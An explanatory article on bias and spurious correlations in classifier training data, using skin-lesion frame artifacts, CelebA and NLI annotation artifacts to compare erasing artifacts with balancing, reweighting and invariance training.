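# Removing bias from training data or teaching the model to ignore it

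## Biased training data and two ways of dealing with it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a skin cancer classifier takes a close-up photograph of a mole and returns "benign" or "malignant". Developers train it on photographs labelled with doctors' diagnoses, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. The trained classifier reflects the regularities in those photographs, including some that have nothing to do with medicine.

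Bias in training data is a systematic pattern in how people gathered or labelled the data that ties an irrelevant feature to the label. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, illustrate a broader use of the word with a credit-scoring system that relies on race or gender. They consider the technical difference between the two uses small, and many methods apply to both. Developers can deal with a biased training set in two ways. They can remove the irrelevant feature from the data, or they can leave it in, sometimes even adding more of it, and train the model so that the feature doesn't affect the answer.

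### Black frames around malignant moles

Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, documented one such bias in enough detail to allow calculations. They labelled 2,000 skin photographs by hand and pooled them with existing public annotations, which gave 2,001 benign and 2,000 malignant images. They recorded the artifacts in each image, which are concrete features, such as a ruler or a black frame, that came from how the data were made. "Frame" covers anything from dark corners to a complete black border.

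| Artifact | Benign images | Malignant images | Class ratio | Share malignant among images with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 104 (5.20%) | 521 (26.05%) | 5.01 | 83% |
| Ruler | 422 (21.09%) | 586 (29.30%) | 1.39 | 58% |
| Hair | 958 (47.88%) | 868 (43.40%) | 0.91 | 48% |
| No artifact | 538 (26.89%) | 268 (13.40%) | 0.50 | 33% |

The class ratio is the percentage in the malignant column divided by the percentage in the benign column, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Hair has a ratio close to 1, but frames are five times as common around malignant moles as around benign ones.

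The last column follows from the counts. When the two classes are equally large, the chance that a framed photograph shows a malignant mole is

0.2605 / (0.2605 + 0.0520) ≈ 0.83.

So a program can ignore the mole, label every picture that has a frame "malignant", and be right 83% of the time.

That figure depends on the equal split. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, point out that melanomas are extremely rare in real populations compared with harmless moles, and that researchers rebalance their datasets because most models cannot handle the imbalance. If only 2% of the photographs showed malignant lesions, a frame would raise the chance of malignancy to about 9%. As long as the two frame percentages hold, a frame multiplies the odds of malignancy by five, whatever the share of malignant lesions in the dataset.

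### Why training uses the frame

The standard training method goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation. A loss function gives each answer a penalty, small when the answer fits the label and large when it does not, and training searches for the settings that make the average penalty over all training examples as low as possible:

average loss = (1/n) · Σ loss(model's answer for image i, label of image i).

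The training objective includes images and labels but not the reason behind an answer. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to this omission. Because the objective takes no account of the irrelevant attribute, training favours that attribute when it correlates with the label and is easy to learn.

Suppose a mole's appearance alone gives a 20% chance of malignancy, or odds of 1 to 4. If the photograph has a frame, the odds become roughly 5 to 4, or 56% (assuming that frames are unrelated to the mole's appearance within each class), and the model's answer changes from benign to malignant. This reasoning is correct on the training data, and a model that ignored the frame would have a higher average loss. But at a clinic whose camera puts a frame around every photograph, the frame carries no information. The model still multiplies the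 odds by five, so with a 50% cut-off it classifies as malignant any mole whose appearance alone suggests more than about a 17% chance of malignancy.

Networks often rely on features like the frame more than the statistics warrant, and Steinmann and colleagues collect several explanations. Training tends to settle on whatever is simplest to learn, and a black border is simpler than the texture of a melanoma. If the relevant feature is noisier than the irrelevant one, the irrelevant one can also be the better predictor in the available data. And very large networks can memorise the few examples that contradict the easy rule (here, the 104 framed benign moles) while still relying on the rule. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified mathematical model of training, that a frequent and strong irrelevant feature can be learned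 faster than the relevant one in the early stages. But simplicity is probably not the whole explanation, because Steinmann and colleagues also cite work in which models picked up an irrelevant feature that was no easier to learn.

Real networks behave this way with frames. When Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues pasted frames onto test photographs, nearly all the predictions that changed went from benign to malignant.

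### Core features, shortcuts and groups

The core feature is the one the prediction should be based on, in this case the lesion. A spurious correlation is an association between some other feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a model has learned to use. The last two terms differ because a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a given model never uses. Researchers have also documented shortcuts outside medicine. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds and infrequent words in text.

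*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines shortcut learning by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but it no longer does during deployment. Frames fit this definition if their link with malignancy disappears once the model is in use. However, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed definition.

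To measure the damage, researchers sort examples into groups. A group contains all examples that share both a label and an artifact status. The skin sample has four:

- benign without a frame: 1,897 images
- benign with a frame: 104
- malignant with a frame: 521
- malignant without a frame: 1,479

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. A model that gets every framed benign mole wrong and everything else right would have an overall accuracy of 97.4% but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

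Real models can come close to this. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell whether the celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. It was right about 95% of the time overall, but it failed to identify 63% of the blond men in the test set as blond. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images.

### Why an ordinary test does not reveal the fault

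Developers normally check a model on images they held back from training. These images come from the same collection, so they have the same frames in the same proportions, and the shortcut works on them too. A rule that labels every framed mole malignant and every unframed one benign gets 60% right on the annotated skin sample, and would get about 60% on any test set like it. At the clinic with a frame around every photograph, the same rule labels every mole malignant and, if half of them are, is right half the time. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, stress that developers also use held-back data to choose between models and to tune them, so a shared bias misleads them there as well.

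Bissoto and colleagues showed in 2019 how much of a test score can come from things other than the mole. They blacked out the lesions in two standard skin datasets, then hid the outlines too, and finally covered most of each picture with a black square of at least 250 by 250 pixels (the whole image was 299 by 299). They trained and tested networks on what remained. They report that even with the lesion hidden, a network scored above a benchmark that 157 German dermatologists had set on intact images. The comparison favors the network, because the dermatologists judged different pictures. The experiment does establish that the backgrounds in these datasets contain some information about the diagnosis, though not how much a network would use it when the mole is visible.

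Classifiers that fail in this way are called Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that became a scientific sensation around 1900 because he could apparently count. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Hans was right in about 90% of cases by picking up the questioner's reactions. His trainer gave these cues involuntarily and unknowingly, as *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) recounts. When Hans could not see the questioner's face, he could not answer. Every successful demonstration had included a visible person who knew the answer, much as every image in a biased test set comes with the same clues as the training images. Some Clever Hans predictors identify horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and others identify pneumonia by markers that reveal which hospital took the X-ray.

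### Is the fault in the data or in the algorithm?

One answer is that a model only repeats what its data contain, so the way to get a better model is to collect better data. The classic evidence comes from *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011). They trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve popular image collections an image came from. Most of the collections had been intended to be as varied as possible, yet the classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% for random guessing. They then trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks real cars above everything else, fell from 53.4% on the training collection to 27.5% on the others.

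Torralba and Efros argued that some gaps in training data would make any algorithm fail. If every "car" in a collection is a race car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family sedan from the side. But they also took seriously the possibility that the algorithms of the day might just be poor at telling what matters, since people grow up in small, unrepresentative surroundings and still learn to see.

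A decade later, Hooker (2021) argued in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* that a model does not merely reflect its dataset, because design choices can amplify a bias. Recognising this, Hooker argued, opens up remedies that take less work than comprehensive data collection. Repairing the data by resampling or reweighting requires people to know in advance which features cause the problem, and to have complete labels for those features and all their proxies.

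The blond-hair study is evidence for this because it holds the data fixed. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues removed 95% of the network's weights during training, a way of shrinking a model called pruning. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which the network wrongly called men blond rose by about 50% relative to its starting point, against 6% for women. In absolute terms the increase for men was small, from 0.93% to roughly 1.4%, which is still well below the women's 4%. The opposite error, overlooking blond hair, grew more for women in relative terms. The study is therefore strong evidence that a design choice can redistribute errors between groups while the data stay the same, but weaker evidence that the smallest group is always the one harmed.

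A later paper, *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), found that networks can lose up to 90% of their weights without added bias if engineers prune and fine-tune them suitably. Pruning therefore does not inherently add bias, but the finding fits Hooker's broader point, since the outcome again depended on how people trained the model. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because the link between frames and malignancy originates in the data, while training affects how heavily a model relies on it.

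Torralba and Efros remark that it makes little sense to speak of a bias-free picture of the world without specifying an observer and a task. A standard example is a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water because they live there, not by an accident of sampling. The background is a spurious feature if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but Steinmann and colleagues observe that if the task is to classify by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the plumage is a distraction. Similarly, someone who wanted to know which clinic's equipment took a photograph of a mole would treat the frame as the core feature and might crop out the mole. Some features are also partly informative for the intended task, which makes it harder to decide whether to discard them.

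### Erasure and invariance

People who decide that the frame should not affect the prediction can aim for either erasure or invariance. Erasure removes the artifact, or the information about it, from the input or from the model's internal representation of the input, for example by cropping the photographs. Invariance means that the prediction stays the same when only the artifact changes, so a mole gets the same answer with or without a frame. Training for invariance changes how the decision depends on the information about the artifact, rather than removing that information.

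Researchers usually divide remedies into data-centric and model-centric ones, as *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) describes. This division does not match the one between removing bias and teaching the model to ignore it. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues edit the data, pasting frames at random onto training images of both classes, but they do so to teach the model to ignore the frames. Conversely, an engineer can leave the images unchanged and erase the network's internal trace of the frames.

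Removing a feature from a dataset is different from removing only its association with the label. Suppose one developer crops the frames out of every photograph, while another balances the dataset so that frames occur in 26% of benign and 26% of malignant images. Neither dataset rewards a model for treating a frame as a sign of cancer, but the balanced one still contains frames. Torralba and Efros had something similar to balancing in mind for boats, which nearly always appear on water. They wanted to add many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea with no boat in them, rather than erase the water.

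The model trained on cropped images has had no training on frames, so if the cropping tool misses one in the clinic, there is no telling how the model will respond. The other model was trained on hundreds of framed moles with both diagnoses, so relying on the frame would have made it less accurate. The advantage of cropping is that when it removes the frame completely, the model has no frame to misuse, and nobody has to trust that the training worked. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues doubt that removal is often complete. They call it tedious and warn that retouching hair or reflections out of a photograph tends to leave remnants or create new artifacts.

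## Erasing the artifact from each input

Cropping removes a frame at the edge of a picture, but not a ruler beside the mole or a hair across it. To erase those, developers mark the artifact's pixels in each image and replace them. They then have to do the same to every image the model receives in use.

### Locating the artifact and filling the gap

Developers record the location of an artifact in a mask, a second image of the same size with one value where the artifact is and another everywhere else. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) made masks for ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs taken through a dermatoscope, the magnifier doctors use to examine moles. To mark a dark border, an annotator covered the photograph with a half-transparent white layer and adjusted a black circle on it until the circle contained the whole area outside the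 shadow. Annotators outlined ink marks with a brush. The team found dark borders in 9,187 images, rulers in 3,445 and ink in 621.

Hairs are thin and overlap, so a neural network called ChimeraNet drew the first version of the hair masks, which annotators could then correct. On HAM10000, an older collection of about 10,000 such photographs, ChimeraNet classified 98.23% of pixels correctly. This figure is high partly because most pixels are not hair. The Jaccard index, a stricter measure, divides the number of pixels marked as hair in both the network's mask and the reference mask by the number marked in either. ChimeraNet scored 0.65, which means it missed about a fifth of the hair if the two masks are equally large.

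The simplest fill is a constant colour such as grey, but it can leave a patch in the shape of whatever it covers. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports a test on 1,000 pictures of birds. A standard classifier still gave the right answer for 13.3% of the pictures after the bird was greyed out and for 26.4% after it was blurred. Inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible content based on the surroundings, left the classifier less to recognise.

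A rectangular mask avoids the telltale outline but destroys more of the picture. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) describes both kinds of mask, with grey and inpainted fills, and settles on grey rectangles. Its method keeps the main object out of the removed region, which is possible only where the two don't overlap.

Erasure is much easier in a table, where each row is a case and each column a feature. A lender who does not want a credit model to use race can delete the race column, which leaves no gap to fill and requires no detector that could miss something. The lender can delete the column just as easily when the model is in use.

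With images, cleaning the inputs a model receives in use matters a great deal, even if its training data was clean. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on 5,512 photographs without dark corners, half of them melanomas, and tested it on 4,124 photographs that had them. This is like training a network on perfectly cleaned data and then using it on uncleaned images. When the dark corners were large, the network called nearly everything melanoma and recognised only 1% of the harmless lesions as harmless, although nothing in its training had linked dark corners to melanoma. Pewton and colleagues link the result to the dark brown or black colour of many melanomas.

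They then inpainted the corners of the test images. For large corners, the better method on this measure raised the share of harmless lesions recognised from 1% to 50%, but the share of melanomas recognised fell from 99% to 72%. Accuracy rose from 51% to 61%. Inpainting small corners made practically no difference. Over the whole test set, accuracy rose only from 57% to 59%, far below the 82% the network had reached on held-back images without dark corners. Some of the remaining gap may come from other differences between the two sets of photographs.

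### The case for erasure

If erasure is complete, its benefit doesn't depend on how the model works. Write clean(x) for the cleaned version of an image x. Suppose that

clean(mole with frame) = clean(mole without frame).

Then any model that receives only cleaned images, including one built later, must give the same answer for both, because it receives the same input twice.

People can also inspect the result. A dermatologist can check the cleaned photographs for remaining rulers, but nobody can check a network's weights that way. The work is also reusable. Wegley and colleagues published their masks as separate files, so other developers can choose a different fill or leave some artifacts in place.

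Cropping every image to the same central area satisfies the equation, provided no frame extends into that area. Inpainting only the framed images usually doesn't, because they end up with invented corners while the unframed images keep their real ones.

### Hiding the lesion and hiding the background

Experiments on skin images mostly report results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A classifier scores each image for how likely the lesion is to be malignant. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Perfect ranking gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. An AUC below 50% means the model ranks benign images above malignant ones more often than not.

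In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues did the reverse of erasing artifacts. They covered up the core feature, the lesion, and kept the artifacts to see what a network could learn from the rest of the picture. On 2,594 ISIC photographs, AUC was 86.3% with intact images and still 71.1% when a black box hid the lesion and most of its surroundings. As a check, they also trained a network on completely black images, and it scored 50%.

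They repeated the experiment with networks trained on ISIC and tested on 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The box lowered AUC from 83.5% to 71.5%. They suggest that the background clues still worked on this collection because it may share the same bias as ISIC, in which case even a test on outside data can overstate a model's performance.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, replaced the background behind every lesion, in training and in testing, with the pixel-by-pixel average of all the training images. The table gives the AUC for original and average backgrounds, including versions in which they also covered the lesion.

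| What happened to the lesion | ISIC, original | ISIC, average | Atlas, original | Atlas, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left visible | 86.3 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 77.1 |
| Blacked out, outline kept | 77.3 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| Covered by a box | 77.1 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| Covered by a box of at least 250 × 250 pixels | 71.1 | 59.8 | 71.5 | 64.1 |

Replacing the background while leaving the lesion visible lowered performance within ISIC by 4.8 points. This drop is hard to interpret because a model that stops using a shortcut should do worse on a test set where the shortcut works. But the drop on the Atlas was larger, at 6.4 points. Perhaps the shortcuts worked there too, or perhaps the skin around a lesion contains legitimate information. The masks are another possible reason. ISIC supplied outlines of the lesions, but a program had to estimate them for the Atlas, so the erasure probably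 removed some of the lesion and left some of the background.

The lower rows show how much a mask can reveal. When the average picture replaces the background and a box covers the lesion, images differ only in the size and position of the box, yet AUC was 67%. Lesion size is a legitimate clue for a dermatologist, but Bissoto and colleagues note that the photographs were not kept to a comparable scale.

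*The Effects of Masking in Melanoma Image Classification with CNNs* (Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, 2021) compared masking with cropping on 7,818 ISIC photographs. Blacking out everything except the lesion and a narrow margin lowered AUC from 94.8% to 93.0% and accuracy from 90.9% to 87.0%. Cropping to a rectangle around the lesion gave an AUC of 95.5% and an accuracy of 91.1%, which is not a significant change. A crop keeps a little of the surrounding skin, and enlarging it to the network's fixed input size shows the lesion in more detail, which could compensate for the lost background.

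They recommend cropping images while building the dataset. However, they dropped an image from their own cropped set whenever the program that outlined the lesions produced an implausibly small outline. This removed 173 photographs, including 14 of melanomas, and a clinic couldn't exclude patients just because the software failed to find their moles.

### Trap sets

The ordinary tests in both studies could not show whether erasure had removed a harmful shortcut or useful information. Bissoto and colleagues therefore built trap sets in 2020. They labelled seven artifacts by hand (dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches) and divided the photographs so that the link between artifacts and malignancy was strong in the training set and reversed in the test set. A model that relies on the artifacts will do well in training but badly on the test.

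They compared three treatments. The first left the images unchanged, and the second put the average picture behind every lesion. The third was adversarial unlearning, which trains the network so that its internal representation contains as little information as possible about the artifacts. They also tested each trained model on the Atlas, as a more natural check. The figures are AUCs, with the variation over five splits of the data.

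| Network | Treatment | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Unchanged | 44.7 ± 1.5 | 72.2 ± 2.1 |
| ResNet18 | Background erased | 62.4 ± 3.3 | 70.5 ± 1.0 |
| ResNet18 | Adversarial unlearning | 51.4 ± 1.7 | 76.0 ± 0.9 |
| Inceptionv4 | Unchanged | 52.6 ± 1.8 | 78.5 ± 1.6 |
| Inceptionv4 | Background erased | 55.8 ± 2.4 | 72.4 ± 1.2 |

The unchanged ResNet18 did worse than chance on the trap test, with an AUC below 50%. Erasing the background raised its score by almost 18 points, while adversarial unlearning raised it by fewer than 7. On the Atlas, unlearning added about 4 points, while erasure made little difference or slightly lowered the score. With the larger Inceptionv4 network, erasure gained only 3 points on the trap test and lost 6 on the Atlas, which makes the ResNet18 result look less reliable.

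Bissoto and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers should deal with bias in feature space, meaning the network's internal representation, rather than in the pixels. They treat the low trap score after erasure as further evidence that the problem is hard to solve in pixels, although 62.4% was the best trap score any of their models reached. Their better argument is that hair, gel bubbles and sometimes rulers lie on top of the lesion, so replacing the background leaves them in the picture. That is a fair objection to background replacement, but less so to tools that remove individual hairs.

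### Tests of hair removal

Hair is a useful test case because it is only weakly correlated with the diagnosis. In the annotated sample from the previous section, 48% of benign and 43% of malignant images contained hair, so a model gains little from using it as a shortcut. If removing hair changes accuracy much in data like these, it is probably because the hair or its removal altered the image, rather than because the model lost a shortcut.

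Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested hair removal on HAM10000 in *Less Is More*. HAM10000 contains several photographs of some lesions, and an existing split had placed 765 lesions in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The team made a new split without overlap and kept the network and training procedure fixed. They removed hair with DullRazor, which highlights small dark structures with a filter, marks every pixel above a threshold as hair, and fills the marked pixels from their neighbours.

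In a single training run, hair removal lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 81.0%. Balanced accuracy, which gives each of the seven diagnoses equal weight, fell further, from 64.9% to 60.2%, so accuracy must have fallen more on the rarer diagnoses. Over three runs, hair removal combined with contrast enhancement lowered average accuracy from 82.1% to 80.3% and balanced accuracy from 66.7% to 60.9%. Contrast enhancement alone left balanced accuracy unchanged in the single run, which points to hair removal as the cause, though one run is weak evidence. Truong and colleagues suggest that successive edits may alter useful colours, textures and borders. A filter for small dark structures could well mistake the fine streaks inside some lesions for hair.

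An earlier comparison provides only weak evidence for removal. In *The effect of hair removal and filtering on melanoma detection*, Quishpe-Usca, Cuenca-Dominguez and colleagues (2024) combined a very similar hair remover with four noise filters. Accuracy was 91.1% on the original images and between 90.0% and 91.3% on the processed ones. They conclude that the best combination improves the model, but with 1,000 test images, the gain is only two more images classified correctly, and the model found three fewer melanomas. They never tested hair removal without a filter.

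There may usually be little to repair. *Don't Tear Your Hair Out* (2021) concludes that modern classifiers are robust to hair under realistic conditions. But *Influence of hair presence on dermoscopic image analysis by AI* (2024) found that performance on HAM10000 was best with a few hairs and dropped significantly when hair was abundant. A developer might therefore do better to remove hair only from very hairy images, but editing only some of the images creates another problem.

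### Traces of the repair

Suppose that a program inpaints the frames in the annotated skin sample, where frames surround 26.05% of malignant and 5.20% of benign moles. Suppose also that it finds 80% of the frames in each class. The images then divide as follows:

| | Malignant | Benign | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an inpainted area | 20.8% | 4.2% | 5.0 |
| Still has a frame | 5.2% | 1.0% | 5.0 |

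If the inpainted areas are recognisable, they predict malignancy as well as the frames did. The frames that the program missed are rarer than before but just as predictive. Finding all the frames would empty the bottom row but leave the ratio in the top row unchanged. In general, as long as the program edits only images with the artifact and is equally thorough in both classes, the traces of its edits have the same class ratio as the artifact had.

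This calculation shows that the information would be there, but whether a network would use it depends on how easily it can recognise the fill. Modern tools don't necessarily solve this problem, even if people can't see the edit. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that a common type of AI inpainting slightly alters the whole picture, including the parts it was supposed to leave alone, and that most programs for detecting edited images rely on this trace. When they restored the original pixels outside the edited area, the accuracy of two commercial detectors fell from over 90% to about 55%.

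Putting the original pixels back is therefore a sensible precaution, but the filled area remains. A more thorough remedy is to treat all images alike. In one experiment, Nunnari and colleagues kept only a central circle of every photograph, removing the corners whether or not they were dark. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.3%. Alternatively, a developer could inpaint random areas in the unframed images until repairs were equally common in both classes. The repairs would then no longer predict the label, but the developer would be adding artifacts to the data rather than erasing them.

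### Features that stand in for the erased one

Even perfect erasure removes only the feature the developer targeted. Other features, called proxies, may correlate with it closely enough to replace it. In a lender's data, for example, postcode can stand in for race.

How much a proxy preserves follows from the same kind of arithmetic. Imagine the skin sample as a table with one column for frames and another for the camera model. One model took 90% of the framed photographs and 5% of the unframed ones, regardless of diagnosis. The developer deletes the frame column. That camera still accounts for

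0.90 × 26.05% + 0.05 × 73.95% ≈ 27.1% of malignant images

and

0.90 × 5.20% + 0.05 × 94.80% ≈ 9.4% of benign images.

So a photograph's odds of malignancy are multiplied by 2.9 if it came from that camera, compared with 5 if it has a frame. The developer has weakened the shortcut but not removed it, and the table no longer has the column that would make the problem easy to notice.

In images, the proxies can be impossible for people to find. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On X-rays the networks reached AUCs above 90%, although human experts know of no obvious sign of race in such images. The researchers tested explanations such as body mass index and the distribution of diseases, and none accounted for the result. The networks also continued to work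 on heavily filtered images. A hospital that deletes race from its records therefore can't assume that a model trained on its X-rays has no access to it. (Whether a diagnostic model uses the information is a separate question.)

*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined two large collections of everyday photographs and found cues to gender at every level, from the average colour of a picture to people's poses and positions. Blurring faces or covering people would leave many of these cues in place. The paper concludes that removing gender cues from such datasets is largely infeasible, and that developers should instead build models that are robust to them.

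In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues suspected something similar about skin images. None of their seven artifacts correlated strongly with malignancy on its own, and these correlations seemed too weak to explain how well networks performed when the lesion was hidden. They reasoned that the networks were either combining many weak clues or using differences in equipment and procedure that people cannot see, and they thought the second explanation was more likely.

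In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) showed that networks learn from differences of this kind. They studied vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in the pixels, for example through compression, sharpening or the choice of lens. These traces are correlated with what a picture shows, since people photograph different things in different ways. In a collection of about 40 million captioned images with camera data, football pictures tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

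To test whether such links cause the problem, the experimenters recompressed every training image in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with one of 22 settings. They assigned each class of object a setting and varied how often an image received that setting instead of a random one. The stronger the link, the more the network's answers depended on compression. With strong links, the network also became worse at recognising objects in the ordinary test images. Surprisingly, it became better at detecting resizing and camera make, which the experimenters had not manipulated. Networks apparently learn to attend to low-level traces in general, so if one trace is erased, they might use several others instead.

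The traces also can't be masked, because they are invisible and can extend over the whole image. Randomly blurring the training images made a network noticeably less sensitive to processing such as compression, but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images an AI generator had produced from scratch, all saved with identical compression settings. These networks were still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. The generator may have learned to imitate the traces along with the objects.

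Making the traces unreliable worked better. When Stojnić and colleagues combined random blurring with random colour changes and random conversion to greyscale during training, the network became much less sensitive to both processing and camera traces. Its accuracy at recognising objects in a test set of sketches also rose from 26.4% to 30.0%.

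## Deleting or rebalancing training examples

Developers can also clean a training set by changing which examples the model trains on, or how often it trains on them, without editing any image or sentence. This avoids the traces that inpainting leaves behind, but it can discard a lot of data.

### Dropping every affected example

The simplest method is to throw out every example that contains the artifact. In the annotated skin sample, this removes the 625 framed photographs and leaves 3,376. The sample loses 16% of all its images but 26% of the malignant ones. Dropping every image with any artifact, including hair and rulers, would leave only 806 photographs, a fifth of the sample.

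Deleting all the framed photographs, like cropping, gives the model no training on frames. Deleting only the framed malignant ones would be worse, because the 104 framed photographs left would all show benign moles, and a frame would perfectly predict a benign mole in the training data.

Deletion also has to happen before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks that had learned a spurious pattern from a few examples still relied on it about as much after the experimenters removed those examples and continued training. The additional training lasted 70 passes through the remaining data, as many as in the original training.

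### Balancing the groups

Balancing leaves frames in the data but makes them equally common in both classes, so that

(benign with frame) / (benign without frame) = (malignant with frame) / (malignant without frame).

The table compares several ways of making the two sides equal in the skin sample with dropping all the frames.

| Group | Original | Drop all frames | Delete as few as possible | Cut all groups to the smallest | Repeat images up to the largest |
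|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no frame | 1,897 | 1,897 | 1,897 | 104 | 1,897 |
| Benign, frame | 104 | 0 | 104 | 104 | 1,897 |
| Malignant, frame | 521 | 0 | 81 | 104 | 1,897 |
| Malignant, no frame | 1,479 | 1,479 | 1,479 | 104 | 1,897 |
| Total | 4,001 | 3,376 | 3,561 | 416 | 7,588 |

Deleting 440 framed malignant images is enough to break the link and keeps 89% of the data. Researchers usually go further and use undersampling, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest. Here that discards 90% of the data, but it also stops the model from neglecting a group because it is small.

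Oversampling repeats images from the smaller groups instead. It discards nothing, but each of the 104 framed benign photographs now appears about 18 times, and a large network can memorise them individually. Reweighting has much the same effect without the copies. To make label and artifact independent while keeping the total weight the same, a developer can give each image the weight

(images in its class × images with its artifact status) / (all images × images in its group).

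A framed benign mole then counts about three times, and a framed malignant one 0.6 times.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on four standard datasets. Waterbirds contains birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and CelebA contains the celebrity photographs used in the blond-hair study. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, some of which mention groups such as women or Muslims. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, in which words such as "no" and "never" are the artifact. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent, except for the last row, which follows from the group sizes.

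| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| Groups reweighted | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Groups cut to the smallest | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
| Data kept after cutting | 4.7% | 3.4% | 18.9% | 4.4% |

Removing more than 95% of the training data from Waterbirds and CelebA improved networks' performance on their worst group and made training several times faster. These networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet.

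Deletion was less sensitive to the details of training than reweighting. When Idrissi and colleagues switched off most of the measures that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting but only 1.5 with deletion. They explain this with simple linear classifiers. If training continues until such a classifier gets every example right, the boundary between the classes depends only on the examples nearest to it. Changing the weights of examples doesn't move the boundary, but deleting examples can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) adds that when extreme examples are fairly common, groups of different sizes occupy space unevenly and skew this boundary, and that making the groups equal in size restores the symmetry.

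Balancing did little for MultiNLI, where a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss reached 78.0%. Negation words occur in only about 7% of the pairs, so the shortcut doesn't help with most of them. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation, because losing data hurts the model more than removing the shortcut helps it.

Balancing groups also requires artifact labels, as Hooker pointed out. Reweighting or deleting by class alone doesn't require them for training, but these experiments still used them to choose between trained models. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered the worst-group accuracy of the group-undersampled models by 10 points.

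### Clues in sentence pairs

The best-known artifacts in language data are in sentence-pair datasets for natural language inference, such as MultiNLI. In this task, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Researchers built these datasets by showing crowd workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

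A hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the answer. But for *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI, the Stanford inference dataset, where always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI it was right about 53% of the time.

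The clues came from the workers' habits. They often wrote contradictions by adding "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with nearly any activity. For entailments they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", and for neutral hypotheses they added a purpose or a cause. This may have been encouraged by the instructions, whose example paired dogs running through a field with a neutral hypothesis about puppies running "to catch a stick".

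Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples into easy ones, which the premise-blind classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the models used the same clues as the classifier, although some of the easy examples may be easy even without those clues.

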